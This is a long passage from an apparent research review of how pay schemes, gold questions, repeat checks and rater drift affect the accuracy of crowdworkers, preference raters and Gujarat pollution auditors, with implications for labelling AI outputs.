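Only visible gold did better than the fixed price. Paying more for photographs with more faces gave workers no reason to find every face, since they earned the same for a photograph however many they missed. They could also see which photographs paid most, and did those first.

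The failure of the image-labelling bonus is more surprising, because it paid directly for correct work. But it did not raise workers' total pay. For a photograph with ten faces, a worker on the fixed price could count on $0.44 if the employer accepted the work. Under the bonus scheme, the same worker could count on $0.04 and had to trust the employer for the other $0.36. In the proofreading experiment, workers could earn the bonus on top of their usual base pay.

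The two experiments also recruited workers differently. Ho and colleagues told people about the proofreading bonus after they had accepted the job, whereas Amazon's workers chose from a list that showed the labelling job's guaranteed pay as 4 cents. People who could find better work may have passed it over. Those who took it did worse than workers on the fixed price despite spending a third longer on each photograph, so rushing alone doesn't seem to explain their results.

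Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that workers didn't want to put in extra effort without a guarantee, even though the account that posted the job had a 99% approval rate. This fits a survey by Huang and colleagues, in which 73% of workers said a bonus would make them try harder and 49% said the same of higher ordinary pay. Some added that a bonus mattered only if it came from an employer with a good reputation, because they couldn't otherwise be sure of getting it.

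### Visible gold as teaching and as a threat

For workers in the visible gold group, about one in five photographs was a test for which the researchers already had the correct boxes. Workers couldn't tell which photographs were tests until they had submitted their own boxes. They then saw the correct boxes next to theirs, the number of faces they had missed, the number of boxes that matched no face, and a score. The researchers also warned that workers who fell short of the standard would be barred from future tasks, though they didn't block anyone at this stage.

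The gain over the fixed price was small, just under two points, and it is less certain than the researchers' significance tests suggest. The tests compare individual submissions, but each worker could do as many photographs as they liked, so a few people may have produced a large share of the submissions. Each method also had its own pool of workers, so a couple of unusually good or bad workers could have moved the average.

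Hettiachchi and colleagues then compared several ways of using visible gold, with five responses to each photograph:

- When all the known photographs came at the start, accuracy was 75.5, the same as when they came regularly.
- When they came often at first and then less and less, accuracy was 75.7. The known photographs were the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 8th, 13th and so on, and after the 50th photograph they made up only one in twenty.
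- When they came regularly but good scores earned a bonus of $0.08 or $0.22 and there was no warning, accuracy was 74.7. The difference from the version with the warning could easily be due to chance.
- The final version reached 79.3, or 5.6 points above the fixed price. It started from the schedule that thinned out over time, but anyone who failed a known photograph got another one next. Three failures in a row, with a low enough average, ended the worker's access. There were also two levels of bonus, and a banner showed workers their running accuracy and which level they had reached.

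The experiment can't fully separate what workers learn from visible gold from the effect of the threat of failing the next test, because every group that saw the gold answers also had either a warning or a bonus, and no group faced consequences without seeing the answers.

When all the known photographs came at the start, accuracy declined as people did more work, as it did at the fixed price, but it held steady when tests continued. People are unlikely to forget within one session what a correct box looks like, so the later tests probably kept them trying, although repeated examples may also have refreshed their memory. But many workers in the visible gold groups left after a few photographs. If the careless ones left first, average accuracy would have held steady even if nobody who stayed was trying harder.

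Workers with regular visible gold took 168 seconds per photograph, compared with 183 at the fixed price, which suggests that they were learning from the gold. People who work harder for a reward usually slow down, as those in Harris's study did. Hettiachchi and colleagues also cite experiments by Ujwal Gadiraju and others in which training with known answers improved results by 5% and cut the time taken by 40% across four kinds of crowdwork.

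The final version changed too many things at once to show which of them worked. Most of its advantage came on the most crowded photographs. The researchers suggest that the running score made workers see how much they could lose by labelling a few photographs badly. Blocking the least accurate workers before they could do much more work may also have helped. Removing bad raters is as useful to an employer as improving them, but it doesn't make any individual rater more careful.

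In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) varied instructions and pay separately. They asked 307 people to judge from photographs whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. One group got only a general standard, that a wheelchair user should be able to enter without help. A second group got detailed rules: no steps, no doorstep higher than two centimetres, and a handrail on any ramp. A third got an incomplete version of the rules. Within each group, some people could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

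Accuracy was 85.6% with the full rules, 76.8% with the incomplete ones and 74.9% with the general standard. The bonus made much less difference. Accuracy was 80.1% for people who could earn it and 78.2% for those who couldn't, although the bonus made people spend 27% longer on each photograph. Its effect on accuracy was detectable only among people with the full rules, who reached 86.7% when they could earn it.

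The rules helped partly because the researchers had used them to decide which answers were correct. Someone with only the general standard could study a ramp for a minute, decide that a wheelchair user would manage, and be marked wrong because the ramp had no handrail. Trying harder for a bonus wouldn't fix that kind of mistake. But with only about 50 people in each combination of instructions and pay, the study can't rule out that the bonus helped the other groups a little too.

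Bonuses may have done better in proofreading than in marking faces mainly because nearly everyone knows what a spelling mistake is, so workers only needed a reason to look harder. Workers marking faces were less likely to know how tightly to draw a box or whether to include a blurred face in the background, and seeing the correct answers settled such questions. A new rater with forty pages of guidelines to apply probably gains more from seeing the right answer, while an experienced rater who knows the rules and is getting bored may need the bonus more.

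### When workers recognise the test questions

*All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) explains why it is hard to keep workers from recognising gold questions. Questions with known answers are expensive to produce, so employers have few of them and give the same ones to many workers, who can learn to recognise them by comparing notes. Visible gold makes this easier because it shows each worker exactly which questions were tests.

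Gold questions should have clear answers, spread evenly over the possible choices, and should look like the rest of the work. Workers should rarely see the same question twice. Meeting these requirements takes a large set of questions, which is expensive. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) estimated that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of one project, mainly because experts have to write the answers.

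Showing workers the correct answers also uses up paid work. If one photograph in five is a test, the employer pays for 100 labels to get 80 new ones. Hettiachchi's schedule, which made tests less frequent over time, needed 11 tests in the first 100 photographs, and its advantage grew the longer a worker stayed.

When workers recognise gold questions, the damage depends on what they do with that knowledge. In simulations by Checco and colleagues, workers who answered only the questions they recognised as gold could sometimes pass in a fifth of the usual time. Real workers behaved better in an experiment where the researchers recruited 244 people to read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and decide whether each one mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. Every page had five reviews, one of them gold, and some workers could see which one it was.

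Those workers spent longer on the gold reviews but still got 89.0% of the ordinary reviews right, compared with 65.9% for workers who couldn't see which reviews were gold. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers left out the first three pages, where people were still learning whether to trust the signal. When the signal was unreliable, people worked much as they did without one.

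Checco and colleagues suggest that workers did well on the ordinary reviews because they no longer had to worry about hidden tests. That would count against the idea that fear of rejection keeps people careful. But a 23-point gap that isn't statistically significant must rest on few answers, and it is too uncertain to support much theory. The workers also knew they were in an experiment and did only a few pages. Someone who rates answers all day under a tight time limit has much more to gain from skimming the questions that don't count.

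Once a rater has seen the answer to a question, a later correct response may show only that they remember it. An employer who wants to both teach and measure raters therefore needs separate questions for each purpose.

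## The same crowdworkers over thousands of tasks

Most of the workers who looked for typos or marked faces stayed for one sitting, so those experiments can't show whether paid checkers get worse over weeks. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2017), Hata, Krishna and colleagues examined about nine million annotations that Mechanical Turk workers made over several months, and found almost no decline in quality. They then ran an experiment with stricter and looser standards for accepting work, and concluded that people keep to their own level of accuracy whatever standard the employer sets.

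### Steady accuracy over months

The annotations came from Visual Genome, a collection of labelled images. Some workers described parts of an image in short phrases, some wrote questions and answers about images, and some verified those questions and answers. Verifying is closest to checking AI outputs. A verifier saw an image with a question and an answer, and voted on whether the question was relevant and the answer correct. Each task contained 50 question-answer pairs and took about three minutes. Three people voted on each pair, and the majority decided.

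All three jobs paid a fixed price per task, which the researchers set so that workers could earn $6 an hour. Hata and colleagues focused on people who completed at least 100 tasks. For those who wrote descriptions or questions, accuracy was the share of their work that a majority of verifiers accepted. For verifiers, it was how often they voted with the majority.

| Job | People with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
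|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Verifying questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The average verifier's agreement with the majority moved by only 3.1 percentage points, up or down, so these averages aren't the result of large individual changes cancelling out.

Verifiers also became faster, from 4.5 seconds per pair to under 3.4. At a fixed price per task, that raises hourly earnings by about a third. The writing jobs showed a little of the neglect that the multitask model predicts. Verifiers checked descriptions and questions for correctness but not for variety, and the writing became more repetitive. The share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in the descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in the questions.

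### Strict and lenient standards

Steady accuracy might mean that workers had learned how good their work needed to be and did no better. To test this, Hata and colleagues recruited 1,134 people to judge whether short descriptions matched parts of images. Each task had 58 descriptions, including three gold questions, and a worker's rating was the share of the last 30 gold questions they got right. The standard was a rating of 96% for some workers and 70% for others. The researchers paid for a task if the worker met the standard or got all three of the task's gold questions right. Some workers could see their rating and the standard, while others learned only whether each task had passed.

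Workers who knew they needed only 70% accuracy still averaged 93.6%, while those who knew they needed 96% averaged 95.2%. Workers who couldn't see the standard averaged 93.3% when it was 70% and 94.2% when it was 96%. Neither the standard nor its visibility had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

The standard did affect who stayed. Of the 267 people who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped working once their rating fell below it. Under the visible 70% standard, nearly everyone kept working after their rating dropped.

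Hata and colleagues conclude that less accurate workers remove themselves, but the 96% standard must also have removed some good workers by chance, because it allowed only one mistake in 30 gold questions. A worker who gets 95.5% right, the median in a pilot, would make two or more mistakes in about 39% of sets of 30 questions, compared with 82% for a worker who gets 90% right.

The result seems to conflict with the proofreading experiment, in which an easily met condition for base pay made workers less thorough, but the tasks differed. More effort improves proofreading, whereas it takes only a few seconds to see whether a zebra has stripes. The gold questions were even easier. One paired the description "A very tall sailboat" with an image of a woman in a white dress.

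Because people were steady, a short trial could predict their later work. Hata and colleagues tested this on question writers who completed at least 200 tasks. A writer's average accuracy on their first five tasks, about 70 questions, predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points for assuming that everyone would match the overall average. An employer could choose raters with a trial like this, as long as the work stays the same.

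### What agreement with the majority can hide

Agreement with the majority is a weak measure of care. Verifiers accepted about 88% of the question-and-answer pairs, so someone who approved every pair without looking would have agreed with the majority about 88% of the time, as often as the average long-term verifier did. The verifiers can't all have approved everything, because a majority rejected each of the remaining pairs. The researchers also checked 1,000 majority decisions and agreed with 98.2% of them. But if a careful verifier had gradually started approving everything, their agreement rate might have fallen by only a few percentage points.

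This measure also can't detect a drift that all verifiers share. If they all become more willing to accept vague answers, the majority changes with them and agreement stays the same. Hata and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking three new workers, six months after the original work, to vote on each of 15,000 descriptions and answers. The new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time, which makes a large shared drift unlikely for plain facts about images. It doesn't settle whether verifiers would drift together on a question such as whether an answer is too blunt.

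The 177 long-term verifiers were also a select group, less than 5% of the 3,913 people who did any verifying. Anyone whose work was getting worse could have left before reaching 100 tasks, and anyone who was tired could take a break. The median long-term verifier did 181 tasks, which took about nine hours in all. That is less than a third of the median paid week in the union's survey. On the image descriptions, the busiest 1% worked far longer, the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days, but even they could choose their hours, unlike raters on a fixed shift.

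### Fatigue, learning, changed standards and convergence

A rater's labels can change over time for at least four reasons, and more pay won't fix all of them.

Fatigue can build up over weeks and make people careless. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who were paid by the hour to label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over about ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. Two of the students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which suggests that they were thinking less about each tweet. All three sped up despite their hourly pay, but the sharpest fall in agreement came after their speed had levelled off.

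Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Agreement was 98 on the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, but 65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The students worked much closer together in time on the early batches. The labelling tool hid their answers from one another, but students who so often labelled the same tweet at almost the same time may well have been sitting together and comparing notes. If so, agreement fell partly because they stopped doing this.

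A dip in one person's accuracy is even weaker evidence. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows an image labeller who was nearly perfect for most of a 200-image session, got worse in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers picked that person from 2,571 workers because their accuracy followed this pattern.

Raters label more accurately as they learn the task. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) had reviewers code AI responses in two rounds and compared their work with answers that experts had agreed on. The researchers kept six of the seven reviewers, and those six matched the experts 78.8% of the time in the second round, 4.6 percentage points more than in the first. Because one reviewer was left out, this gain may overstate how much a typical new rater improves.

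People can also change their standard while paying full attention. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to see purple ones as blue. When unethical requests became rare, people began to judge innocuous requests as unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned people and paid them to resist it. As an AI model improves and serious errors become rarer, raters might start to fail answers for faults they used to ignore, and a bonus might not stop them.

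Feedback can shift raters' standard the other way. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When they were told after each image whether they were right, they became more reluctant to report disease if it was rare, and they remained more reluctant in the next block of images. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and may even have reversed slightly. As errors become rarer, raters who regularly see visible gold might therefore become more lenient, and those who never see it might become stricter.

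Finally, raters can settle into whatever their reviewers accept. Hata and colleagues estimate that about 7% of their image describers and 2% of their question writers ended up writing much the same sentences about every image. Verifiers kept accepting the sentences because they were true. A rater could similarly learn that reviewers never question a high score for a long answer. The vendor would then see fewer disagreements and might conclude that quality had improved.

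### Repeated items and anchor items

Employers can tell these changes apart with two kinds of test item. A repeated item is one the rater has already judged, which the employer slips back into the work weeks later. An anchor item is a gold question whose answer the employer sets at the start and never changes. Raters should get no feedback on anchors.

| Cause of drift | Repeated items | Anchor items |
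|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More changes in both directions, fewer after rest | Accuracy falls, then recovers after rest |
| Learning | Changes mostly towards the right answer | Accuracy rises |
| Changed standard | Changes mostly in one direction | Errors mostly in one direction, even after rest |
| Convergence on reviewers | Changes mostly towards what reviewers accept | Accuracy stays flat or falls while reviewers' approval rises |

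The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose a rater judges the same 100 answers in March and June, and changes 20 verdicts. If ten go from pass to fail and ten from fail to pass, the rater is inconsistent but no stricter than before. If 17 go from pass to fail and three go from fail to pass, the rater has almost certainly become stricter, because random changes would be that lopsided only about three times in a thousand.

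*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used hidden repeats to check how consistently two people labelled text from research papers. One kept the same label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67. The second person labelled 5.6% of the text from 2026 "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch, which looks more like a new standard than growing tiredness. The repeats showed little of this change, with only two labels changing to "annoying" and none changing from it, but 80 repeats are too few for such a rare label.

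Comparing raters won't reveal a change they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no data from raters, but agreement rates can miss such a shift. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the shorter of two answers in March and only 40% do in June. Two raters chosen at random will agree 52% of the time in both months, even though the majority preference has reversed. Collecting more labels in June would only make the employer more confident in the new preference.

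*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) reports this problem in real evaluation work. Three reviewers at micro1 scored 2,611 recordings, made between March and August 2026, of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the one who had been there from the start. The raw scores showed almost no trend, but after adjustment for who did the scoring, they showed that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

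The gap between those two reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, which chance would not easily explain, so their standards probably weren't fixed. They differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but agreed on whether the video had frozen. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that if both reviewers had become more lenient, the results would look the same as if the agent had improved. New reviewers could help distinguish these explanations by scoring a sample of the March and August recordings without knowing the dates.

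### How often preference raters change their minds

Preference labels can be so inconsistent that drift is hard to see. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people earning $14 an hour compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

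If raters change about a third of their choices when they repeat tasks within three days, the same rate of change after three months is not evidence of drift. An employer would need about 360 repeated tasks at each interval to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in consistency from 68% after three days to 58% after three months.

Other judgments about AI outputs are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were and gave consistent scores when the same pairs came back later in reverse order. They also gave identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. Researchers can use identical pairs to detect a rater who isn't reading, but not a change in what a rater considers "fairly similar."

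Some inconsistency in ratings may have little to do with effort. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, and found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 57% of the cases to people having no real preference, 32% to preferences formed on the spot, and only 9% to confusion about the task or similar problems. If they are right, paying raters to concentrate would not remove most of these inconsistencies, because the raters had no settled opinion to report.

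Inconsistent raters can also bias the results. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But consistent raters aren't necessarily right. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test based on repeated items, even if the employer meant something else.

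None of these studies followed the same preference raters for months, so they can't show how quickly preference labels drift or whether the method of pay affects it.

### A pay rise after six weeks

In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) did vary pay over time, though for filling in questionnaires rather than checking AI outputs. They hired 359 Mechanical Turk workers to fill in a half-hour questionnaire and invited them to do it again six weeks later. The first payment was $0.50, $1 or $2, and the second was the same, double or four times as much. Workers knew both amounts from the start. The table gives the share who came back.

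| First payment | Same pay the second time | Double | Four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| $1 | 35% | 38% | 55% |
| $2 | 45% | 43% | 70% |

Neither the first payment nor the rise affected how many attention checks people passed. The average was about 4.5 out of 5 in both rounds, which left little room for improvement. People who earned more in the first round gave more consistent answers to the personality questions across the two rounds, but the rise had no detectable effect on consistency. The effect of the first payment is uncertain, because higher pay may have brought back a different mix of people. In the lowest-paid group, only seven of the 40 returned.

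Higher pay brought more workers back but did not clearly make them more careful, which is roughly what the principal-agent model predicts for a flat payment. Retention still matters to an employer who wants to measure drift, because repeated items can reveal drift only if the same raters return.

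## Pollution auditors paid for accuracy

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tied pollution auditors' pay to their accuracy for a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose, paid and checked the auditors of industrial plants. False reports of compliance fell sharply. Accuracy pay probably contributed, but it was added to several other changes, so its own effect is much less certain than the combined effect.

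### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

Since 1996, Gujarat has required yearly audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the regulator. Under the usual system, the plant chose and paid its auditor.

A plant could therefore look for an auditor who would give it a clean report, and auditors could win business by being lenient. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But hardly anyone checked the readings, and the prices suggest that many auditors never took them. Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly INR 40,000, but plants paid INR 24,000 (about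 $480) on average.

In a draft of the paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2012), the researchers modelled the price of a false report. To get one, a plant must pay the auditor at least this much more than for a true report:

q × V − ΔV

Here q is the chance that the regulator discovers the lie, V is the value of the future work the auditor would then lose, and ΔV is the extra business that comes from a reputation for leniency. If the regulator almost never finds out, q is close to zero and the price is negative, so auditors would charge less for a false report than for a true one.

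### Random assignment and repeat measurements

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system, while the other 240 kept the usual one. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom they paid a flat INR 45,000 (about $900) from a central fund, enough for a proper audit and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges were licensed to audit a different class of plants, so they weren't competing with the auditors.

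In the model's terms, random assignment and central payment removed most of the reward for leniency, and repeating some readings raised the chance of discovery. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated, but in the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccurate readings.

Accuracy pay began in the second year. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeats to make the pollutants comparable. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged the two. An auditor whose readings all matched the repeats scored 0. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned INR 35,000 per audit, the next quarter INR 40,000 and the most accurate half INR 52,500, which kept the average at INR 45,000.

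As published, the formula lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an auditor who reported one pollutant too high and another too low could still get a perfect score of 0. This mattered little in Gujarat, where the main problem was readings that were too low. But under the same formula, a rater who was too strict with half the answers and too lenient with the rest would also get a perfect score.

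### More truthful reports and less pollution

In the last season of 2010, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the usual system. About 56% of the repeat readings were within the legal limit, but auditors had reported that about 85% were, a gap of 29 percentage points. Under the new system, the gap was 23 points smaller. Accuracy pay had by then been in place for most of a year, so the auditors' greater honesty was more than a brief reaction to a new scheme.

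Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of plants as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in chimney smoke, compared with 14% in repeat measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported 73% of plants in that range, compared with 19% in repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

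Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

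### The added effect of accuracy pay

The 23-point fall is the effect of the whole package. To estimate what accuracy pay added, the researchers looked for a jump in reported pollution at the start of 2010, when that pay began. Under the usual system, auditors' readings hardly changed over the two years. Under the new system, readings started higher and then fell by 0.22 standard deviations a year relative to the usual system, presumably because plants were cleaning up. Against that downward trend, readings jumped by 0.257 standard deviations when accuracy pay began (95% confidence interval about 0.08 to 0.44). Since auditors had been reporting too little pollution, the researchers took the jump as a sign that auditors had become more honest.

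The jump is too large to be due to chance, but the researchers did not randomise who received accuracy pay, so the estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened without it. If visits were spread evenly through each year, readings on the fitted lines were about 0.11 standard deviations higher under the new system than under the usual one in 2009, and about 0.15 higher in 2010. The gap grew by only 0.04, and the rest of the 0.257 estimate comes from assuming that readings would otherwise have kept falling at the same rate.

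Cleaner plants may not explain all of that fall. A fall of 0.22 a year adds up to 0.44 over two years, about twice the drop in pollution that the final survey found, though both figures are uncertain. Plants knew when the auditors were coming and may have learned to run their cleaning equipment on those days. Or auditors may have become more lenient as the year went on. If so, the start of a new year, with a new random allocation of plants, could have made auditors stricter again even without a bonus.

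Auditors also received feedback along with the bonus. To explain the formula, the researchers first applied it to each auditor's readings from 2009. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the money from that of seeing a score, as with visible gold in image labelling. These auditors already knew how to measure pollution, but they now had proof that someone was comparing their readings with the repeats.

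One result in the 2012 draft conflicts with the main estimate. More honest reporting should have lowered the share of readings within the limit, but the same method showed that share rising by 7.3 percentage points when accuracy pay began. Duflo and colleagues suggested that a straight-line trend is a poor control for a yes-or-no outcome, and the published table omits this result. They may be right, and the main estimate rose only slightly, to 0.284, when they allowed for curved trends. But the conflict is another reason not to rely on the exact figure.

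The bonus was also too small to explain the honest reporting by itself. Visiting a plant and taking proper measurements cost an auditor about INR 26,000 more than making up the readings, while the most accurate auditors earned only INR 17,500 more than the least accurate. An auditor who cared only about the bonus would have profited more from making up the readings. Auditors reported more truthfully from the first season of 2009, before there was any bonus. They probably feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate, as efficiency-wage theory predicts.

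### Lying for a client and saving effort

Auditors had a motive to lie that most raters don't have, because a plant could reward a false report. In the 2012 draft, false reports were most common for the pollutants that the regulator cited most often when it took action against plants, which suggests that auditors were protecting their clients. If much of the improvement came from removing this motive, the same reform would improve raters' work less.

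But auditors were also saving effort. Under the usual system, they reported even some very clean plants as only just within the limit, which didn't help the client. Writing down a plausible number took less work than measuring. A rater who gives every answer four out of five without reading it is doing much the same thing. The rater is saving time rather than pleasing a client, but either kind of cheating is less worthwhile when a repeat check is likely and the auditor or rater has something to lose.

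A vendor that reviews its own raters and reports their accuracy to the AI developer has the same conflict of interest as a plant that hires its own auditor, because a good report helps the vendor keep its contract. The developer could instead pick a random sample of the labeled items itself and pay people with no ties to the vendor to rate them again.

How well repeat checks work depends on the task. Pollution can change in the ten days between an audit and its repeat, so even an honest auditor won't match the repeat exactly. A false citation will still be false ten days later, so repeat checks test fact-checking better than they tested pollution auditing. When a rater chooses between two decent answers, the repeat is only a second opinion, so a bonus for matching it would partly reward raters for having typical tastes.

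The Gujarat bonus also covered only the readings. Auditors were supposed to recommend ways to reduce pollution as well, and the published results don't show whether accuracy pay led them to neglect that work, as the multitask model predicts.

### What the repeat checks cost

In a report to one of the study's funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers put the cost of the repeats at about $180 per plant per year. The colleges repeated a fifth of the readings, so repeating all of them would have cost about $900, roughly as much as the audit itself. Getting auditors to do their own measurements properly cost about another $400 per plant.

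If a second rater costs the same as the first, repeating one label in five adds 20% to the cost of labelling. If a specialist on $100 an hour repeats the same share of a $20-an-hour rater's work and takes just as long, the cost doubles. One advantage of repeats over gold questions is that the employer can choose which items to repeat after the rater has submitted them, so the rater cannot recognise the test.

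Duflo and colleagues argue against checking auditors very rarely and punishing errors harshly, even though this could save an employer money. When only a few repeat checks decide an auditor's score, bribing the person who does them becomes easier and more worthwhile. Raters are less likely to bribe anyone, but a harsh penalty that depends on a few items would punish many careful raters for bad luck. The threat of one large loss held people's attention in the laboratory, but only for ten minutes at a time.

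### Ranking auditors against one another

Paying by rank fixed the total cost in advance. The researchers didn't have to decide how accurate an auditor should be, and if pollution was unusually hard to measure one season, everyone's scores fell together. Paying raters by rank would similarly protect them against a batch of unusually difficult questions.

The drawback is that one auditor can move up only if another moves down. In 2010, 27 firms worked under the new system, so each quarter of the ranking contained about seven. If they had all become more accurate by the same amount, none would have earned more, and half would still have received the top rate even if all had become equally careless. A ranking therefore gives raters no reason to resist a shared drift in standards. It also gives them a reason to keep useful knowledge from colleagues, such as how to read an ambiguous guideline.

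The incentive was also uneven. A firm earned INR 12,500 more per audit by moving from the second-lowest quarter into the top half, but only INR 5,000 more by moving out of the bottom quarter. A firm safely in the top half gained nothing by improving.

Rankings also need many repeats to be fair. Suppose an employer ranks preference raters by how often a second rater makes the same choice, and careful raters agree as often as OpenAI's did. A rater who chooses at random on half of the pairs would still rank above a careful colleague about 17% of the time after 20 repeats each, and about 4% of the time after 100.

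Finally, the bonus went to audit firms, which may not have shared it with the staff who took the samples. A developer that paid a vendor by accuracy rank would face the same uncertainty, because the vendor could pass the money on to its most careful raters or keep it and dismiss the least accurate ones.

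## Known-answer questions and bonuses in preference labelling

The college staff in Gujarat could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again. A repeat check on a preference label only gives a second opinion, so a bonus for accuracy needs questions whose answers no careful rater would dispute. Developers mostly collect preference labels for questions on which careful raters might disagree.

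### Honest disagreement and pooled labels

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, name two obstacles to paying preference raters by results. The first is that careful raters can disagree. The researchers estimated how people would split over each pair of answers in four public datasets, and in one of them, PKU, most pairs were close to an even split. On such a pair, a rater who reads both answers is about as likely to give the "wrong" label as one who tosses a coin, so an employer learns almost nothing from that label about whether the rater was careful.

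The second obstacle is that nobody can trace an individual rater's effect on the finished model. An AI developer mixes each rater's labels with those of other raters, and often with AI-generated labels, then tests the trained model on dozens of measures.

Employers usually fall back on having an expert inspect some of the labels. Liu and colleagues calculated that, for three of the four datasets, even an ideal inspector who knew exactly how the population would split on every pair would have to check 100 to 500 of a rater's labels to judge reliably how careful that rater was. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would cover 10% to 50% of the work. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling, but it would then need a way to check their work.

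### The Bradley-Terry formula with effort

A follow-up paper by some of the same researchers, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, starts from the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers already use to train reward models. It adds one number for the rater's effort:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the unobserved quality scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The effort parameter, θ, runs from 0 to 1. At θ = 1 this is the ordinary formula, in which a bigger gap in quality makes the rater more likely to choose the better answer. At θ = 0 the gap has no effect, and the rater is equally likely to choose either answer.

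| Gap in quality (r₁ − r₂) | Better answer wins at full effort | At half effort | At no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

On close pairs, halving the effort changes the labels so little that an employer would need hundreds of them to notice.

The formula models carelessness as random noise, so no value of θ describes a hurried rater who always picks the longer answer. When raters share a habit like that, it does more harm than random noise does.

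### A bonus for reaching the pass mark

Liu and colleagues analyse a simple contract in which the company mixes n gold questions into the work and pays every rater a base sum. The company estimates each rater's effort, θ, as the value that makes their answers to the gold questions most likely, and pays a bonus to raters whose estimate is high enough. If all the gold questions are equally clear, this is equivalent to counting correct answers and setting a pass mark.

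With 40 gold questions and a pass mark of 32, as for the $420 bonus in the earlier example, a rater's chance of passing depends on accuracy as follows:

| Accuracy on gold questions | Chance of getting at least 32 of 40 right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98.5% |
| 85% | 86% |
| 65% | 3% |

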